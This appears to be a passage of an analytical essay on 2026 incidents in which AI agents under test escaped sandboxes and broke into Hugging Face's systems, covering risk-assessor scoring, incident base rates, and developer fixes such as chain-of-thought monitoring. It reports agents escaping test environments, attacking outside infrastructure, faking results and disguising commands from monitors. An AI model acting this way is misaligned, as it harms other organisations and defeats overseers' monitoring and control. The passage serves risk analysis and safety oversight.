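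The record doesn't support the stronger claim that testing was missing from the list. OpenAI had designed the sandbox partly to prevent unauthorised network access. The problem also arose in training, where the first messages between agents appeared during tasks that depended on files the agents couldn't reach. Anthropic's review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it couldn't have found similar incidents elsewhere. A better description of the hazard would be persistent agents working on blocked tasks with little supervision, which can happen in training, testing or ordinary use.

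Testing poses a special difficulty because a developer has to choose the containment for a new model before it knows what the model can do. Containment based on the previous model's results may be too weak if the new model is much more capable. A bounding assumption would be safer than a best estimate. For example, the developer could assume that the agents will find an unknown flaw in every service they can reach, and ask what would still stop them.

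OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, so the system in use in July might not have done as well. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, as the alert of 27 June shows.

### How far one event can grade an assessor

Suppose that before July one assessor had put the chance of such an intrusion within a year at 1% and another at 20%. The intrusion was 20 times as likely on the second estimate, so it multiplies the odds that the second assessor was right by 20. If one of them must be right, a reader who had considered the two equally credible should now put about 95% (20/21) on the second. A reader who had thought the first nine times as credible should now put about 69% (20/29) on the second.

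A year without an intrusion would have favoured the first assessor, but only by 99 to 80, or about 1.24 to 1. It would take about 14 such years to offset the evidence from one intrusion.

The calculation assumes that somebody chose the event beforehand. With hindsight, people tend to pick out the prediction that came true. Suppose the two assessors had considered ten separate dangers, and had given each of them a 1% and a 20% chance respectively. One danger materialised and nine did not. If the ten are independent, the evidence for the second assessor is

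(0.20 / 0.01) × (0.80 / 0.99)⁹ ≈ 2.9

The ratio falls from 20 to about 3 because the second assessor also expected several things that didn't happen.

Vague categories cause a similar problem. The prediction "AI agents will cause a security incident" would cover both the intrusion at Hugging Face and an agent that deleted a colleague's files. An assessor who gave it a 90% chance deserves little credit for foreseeing an attack by 700 agents. Verbal ratings are also hard to score. The assessor who said 20% outscores the one who said "low" by 20 to 1 if "low" meant 1%, but by only 2 to 1 if it meant 10%.

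In their own accounts of the incidents, the companies mention no earlier estimate of the chance that agents under test would break into another organisation, so the incidents can't show how accurate any such estimate was. But a single incident can show that a specific assumption was false, such as that a test environment had no internet access.

### Why incident databases cannot supply base rates

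It is hard to calculate how often incidents happen, even from a large collection of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But a base rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for one, and both numbers are hard to get from voluntary databases.

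The number of recorded incidents depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Without that search, a database would have shown no incidents at Anthropic. Suppose one developer has 3 incidents and reports them all, while another has 30 but finds and reports only 3. The database would make them look equally dangerous. If the second developer stopped looking, it would report no incidents and appear safer than the first.

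The count also depends on how an incident is defined. The Anthropic cases could count as one incident if grouped by misconfiguration, three if grouped by organisation, or six if each run is counted separately. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, covers all three organisations together. The entry is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July, so a count of entries by month would place them in September.

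AI incident rates usually can't be calculated the way aviation regulators calculate accidents per flight-hour, because AI developers don't routinely publish how many hours their agents work or how many tests they run. Anthropic's published count of 141,006 runs is a useful exception, but nobody can apply the resulting rate to another company, or even to Anthropic's next model, without knowing which models and tests the count includes.

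A voluntary database is still useful for identifying hazards, because a single report is enough to add one to a list. Estimating rates would require companies to search for incidents in the same way, report all of them and publish how much their systems are used.

### From incidents to catastrophes

Even an accurate incident rate would be only part of an estimate of catastrophic risk:

catastrophes per year = incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe

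The incidents of 2026 are some evidence about the first factor but very little about the second, the chance that an incident escalates into a catastrophe. None of METR's 44 cases did. If they were independent and equally dangerous, an escalation chance above about 6.6% is unlikely, because at 6.6% there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe. The record is consistent with any smaller chance. At 44 incidents a year, a 6.6% chance of escalation would mean about three catastrophes a year, while a one-in-a-million chance would mean about one every 23,000 years.

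The cases also aren't equally dangerous. An agent that fakes a research result has little in common with one that enters another company's servers, and an agent that sets out to do great harm may be different from both. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Some read the message board and refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. This is mildly reassuring, although the refusals did not stop the attack.

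Incidents are more useful for checking single steps in a scenario. For example, in a scenario where AI agents escape human control, a modeller has to estimate whether the agents could falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. A modeller who had treated this step as nearly impossible should now raise the estimate, but would still need to estimate all the other steps.

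### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have paused the run they allowed to continue on 27 June, if they had classed the alert as that severe.

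OpenAI has also created a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. It is extending its misalignment tests to models and unfinished versions that it uses only internally, which would cover models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is also designing its research systems on the assumption that agents may compromise any single part of them, which is close to the bounding assumption described above.

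Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It was arranging an independent review by METR, and it plans to monitor test transcripts more widely and check its testing partners more rigorously. It also suggests telling models explicitly which systems are in scope. This is easy to do and might have prevented some of the harm, since Claude's instructions had been false. The August rise in its misalignment rating was a change to the assessment itself.

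Most of these measures improve safeguards and detection. They should make another intrusion less likely, but neither company's account includes an estimate of how likely one remains. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. With almost no extra work, companies could also write down, before each large test, how likely they think an agent is to reach a system outside the test. Someone could then score these forecasts against what happened.
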